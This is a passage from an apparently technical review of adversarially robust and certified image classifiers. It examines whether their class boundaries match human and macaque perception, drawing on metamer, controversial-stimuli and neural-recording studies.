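Afzal and colleagues left certified images out of their analysis. They would have had few to examine for CIFAR-10, where the verifier produced only 37 certificates across the three networks, compared with 2,231 counterexamples. For MNIST it produced 1,572 certificates. A certificate doesn't include an example for people to judge, so someone has to search the ball for an image that people would put in a different class, without relying on the network's answer. Tramèr and colleagues did this when they showed that a certified MNIST network was often wrong.

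We also can't apply the 7.3% figure for invalid test images to certified ones. The true rate could be lower, because certified images are probably clearer than average. A verifier is more likely to succeed on images far from the network's class boundary. But the rate could also be higher, because AutoAttack was designed to find changes in the network's answer, not in people's, and may have missed many images that people relabel in the 7,371 balls where it failed.

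The images that Bartoldson and colleagues collected could still provide a direct test. If people relabel an image in the ball around a test photograph, every network with a certificate for that ball disagrees with them about the image. RobustBench lists one network, trained by the same method as the certified MNIST network, that has certificates at 8/255 for 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. If the 727 invalid images were spread evenly over the test set, about 230 of them would lie in that network's certified balls. Researchers could find the actual number by comparing the test images behind the 727 with those the network has certificates for, and would then need people to label only the overlap.

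## Whether robust networks draw class boundaries where people do

Adversarial training works on balls around training images, and a certificate covers a single ball. Nearly every image a classifier receives in use lies outside these balls. A network whose answer stays the same within each ball might also classify the remaining images as people do, but the definition of local robustness doesn't require it.

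Robustness near the training images does not determine where a network switches classes between them. In the one-pixel example, suppose a network has training images at brightness 0.20 and 0.80, and assigns a single label throughout a ball of radius 0.10 around each. It then labels images "dark" from 0.10 to 0.30 and "light" from 0.70 to 0.90. People switch at 0.50, but the network could switch anywhere between 0.30 and 0.70, or several times. Any agreement with people in that gap must come from something else, such as the features the network learned in becoming robust.

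### Evidence from people and monkeys

The main reason to expect robust networks to draw class boundaries where people do is that image changes designed with these networks also affect how people classify the images. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used such changes to alter most people's reports of what a photograph showed, while changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect.

Recordings from monkeys show a similar contrast. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from two macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps recognise objects. For each recording site, they fitted two models to predict its response to an image, one using the activations of a standard network and the other using those of a robust network with the same design. Both models predicted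 responses to new photographs about equally well. They then used each model to alter ten photographs in steps meant to raise or lower the response, and showed the results to the monkey the next day. In the first monkey, the average correlation between the intended steps and the responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. These averages come from only five sites per monkey, but the difference is large in both.

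Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, also steered IT neurons with a robust network. In three macaques, their changes to photographs typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, less than the network predicted. The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, which shows that neural responses are an imperfect guide to class. They didn't test a standard network, so the result doesn't show how much robustness helped.

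Simulations based on human brain scans support the same conclusion. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used existing scans of four people to build models of brain regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. When a model used a standard network, tiny changes to a photograph could greatly alter its prediction but had little effect on other models. Changes designed with robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. Those designed to raise the face region's predicted response also made images look more face-like. The researchers did not scan anyone looking at the altered images, which they offer as predictions for future experiments.

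These studies concern targeted changes to particular photographs. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, tested whether robust networks also resemble the visual system across many different images. They used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight classes. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in the neural responses that best separates the two. This places each car picture on a scale from car-like to plane-like. They did the same with networks' activations and checked whether the same cars came out as plane-like.

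After a correction for noise, the correlation between the two monkeys was 0.57. Between monkeys and networks it averaged 0.29 for 43 standard networks and 0.27 for nine robust ones. With two monkeys and 100 neurons from each, that difference of 0.02 means little, but there is no sign that robust training makes networks more like the monkeys. It did make the networks more like one another, with an average correlation of 0.69 among the robust ones.

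### Images that a network treats as equivalent

Another way to compare a network with people is to find differences between images that barely affect the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations at one layer of a network almost matched those for a photograph. Later layers then match too, and the network gives both images the same class. They call the adjusted image a model metamer. If the differences between the two images barely affect people either, people should still recognise the object in the metamer.

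Participants chose among 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers of ordinary networks, and many of these metamers look like static. They recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, but training on random changes of the same size did not produce this improvement. Metamers from the late layers of every network were still harder to recognise than natural images.

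Greater robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two networks that resisted attacks about equally well, and people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's.

Their explanation is that robustness requires the decision region for a class such as "cat" to include the images that people can't distinguish from a given cat photograph, but allows it to include any amount of static as well. Metamers resemble the invariance errors found inside balls, but they are generated from noise with no distance limit, so a certificate for a small ball around the photograph doesn't apply to them.

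### Images on which two networks disagree

Static is a poor test of where the boundary between two classes lies, because people don't put it in either class. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed testing networks on images that two of them confidently put in different classes. At least one network must be wrong, whatever the right answer is. People can judge the finished image, so the search for these images doesn't have to assume, as an ordinary attack does, that the class people see stays the same inside the ball.

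For networks 1 and 2 and classes A and B, the search tries to raise the score

min { p₁(A), 1 − p₁(B), p₂(B), 1 − p₂(A) },

where p₁(A) is the probability, according to network 1, that the image contains class A. The score is high only if network 1 detects A but not B and network 2 detects B but not A. The program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels.

Golan and colleagues asked people to rate how likely each class was to be present in an image and compared the ratings with the networks' probabilities. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks predicted the ratings of 60 people better than ordinary networks did. A network that had also learned which images are likely to occur did better still, though not on the controversial images alone. On MNIST, with 30 people, a network trained against ℓ2 changes came fourth of nine, and one trained against ℓ∞ changes did significantly worse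 than the leading model. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the other participants' average did.

There is some evidence that robust training brings networks' class boundaries closer to people's, at least on CIFAR-10. But Reznik and colleagues, including Golan, point out that when both networks were robust, the images often showed nothing people could recognise. They therefore designed a new test with larger, more recognisable images.

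### A test on 1,008 generated images

Instead of adjusting pixels directly, Reznik and colleagues searched among pictures that an image generator can produce. The generator, BigGAN, had learned from ImageNet to turn a class and a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. They made each image as follows:

1. They took two of four robust ImageNet networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other.
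2. A program proposed 22 inputs to the generator. Each had 128 numbers for the picture and two more that set the mixture of the target classes.
3. Both networks classified the 22 pictures. The program scored each picture by −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B), which is close to zero only if each network is almost certain of its own target.
4. The program proposed new inputs near the most successful ones, and repeated this for up to 500 rounds.

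The program also kept the 128 numbers within the range typical of the generator's training so that the pictures would contain object-like forms. Four networks form six pairs, and eight classes give 56 ways to assign two different targets. Three images for each combination of network pair and target assignment make 1,008 images in total.

Sixty people each judged 168 images with no time limit, and every image received ten judgements. They chose between the two target classes and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual's choice.

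| Prediction | Images | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

Ambiguous pictures don't explain the low scores in the first row. On images that all ten people put in the same class, the targeted networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, and when people said they were certain, 48.0% to 52.6%. Two of the four networks showed a weak correspondence on a measure that took confidence into account.

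### What the scores near 50% mean

The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. Their scores on those images therefore add up to 100%, and the average over all four networks must be 50%. This would be true even if all four networks were close to human judgement and the search had found their rare mistakes.

An individual network's score is not fixed in this way. If one network had drawn its boundaries where people do, its predictions would have matched people's choices in almost all its contests, and the other networks would have scored lower. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with realistic disagreement between participants. That network matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time. None of the four networks scored this high with real participants,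 which shows that each was wrong about many images on which people agreed.

The first two rows of the table still don't compare networks and people fairly, because the program searched for each network's weaknesses and nobody can run the same search on a person. The 17 further networks, from RobustBench, allow a fairer comparison, since the researchers used none of them to make or select images. These networks agree with people 67.3% of the time on average, which is a little over halfway between chance (50%) and the rate at which people agree with one another (81.3%). The researchers chose the images to divide robust networks, so the 67.3% doesn't measure how often these networks agree with people on ordinary photographs.

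The higher scores on images made for other networks suggest that many of a network's errors are specific to that network. Similarly, Feather and colleagues found that people's recognition of a network's metamers closely tracked recognition by other networks. In related work on neurons, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that some networks can't generate images that drive visual neurons effectively, but can predict which images from other networks will.

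The 17 networks' benchmark accuracy under a strong attack at 4/255 ranged from 42.3% to 64.4%, but the more accurate networks did not match people significantly more often. With so few networks, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also included no ordinarily trained networks, so it can't show whether robust training helps or harms agreement with people. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are better evidence on that question, and they favour robust training.

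### What a certificate implies outside its ball

All four target networks were adversarially trained within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 around photographs. The 1,008 images are not altered versions of those photographs, and the search had no limit on distance from them. As Reznik and colleagues also stress, the errors therefore don't show that training failed inside the balls. They also don't contradict any certificate, because the study measured robustness with attacks and certified none of the networks.

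A certificate restricts the network's boundary only inside the ball, so networks A and B in the one-pixel example could both get a certificate for the same ball even though they switch to "light" at different points. Certificates for several balls cover all the images in those balls but not the gaps between them.

Robust networks also cannot safely replace people in checking the same-class assumption. They are useful for finding small changes that might alter the class people see, since changes that affect the networks often affect people too. But human observers still need to judge whether a particular change has altered the class, because the networks often misjudge images on which people agree.

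Suppose a network classifies one of the 1,008 images as a lion, but all ten people call it a golden retriever. A verifier could still certify a ball centred on that image. If the same-class assumption holds in the ball, the certificate proves that the network makes the same mistake throughout. In a test set, the label of the centre would reveal the error. An image the network receives in use has no such label, so a certificate can't show whether the network's answer is right.
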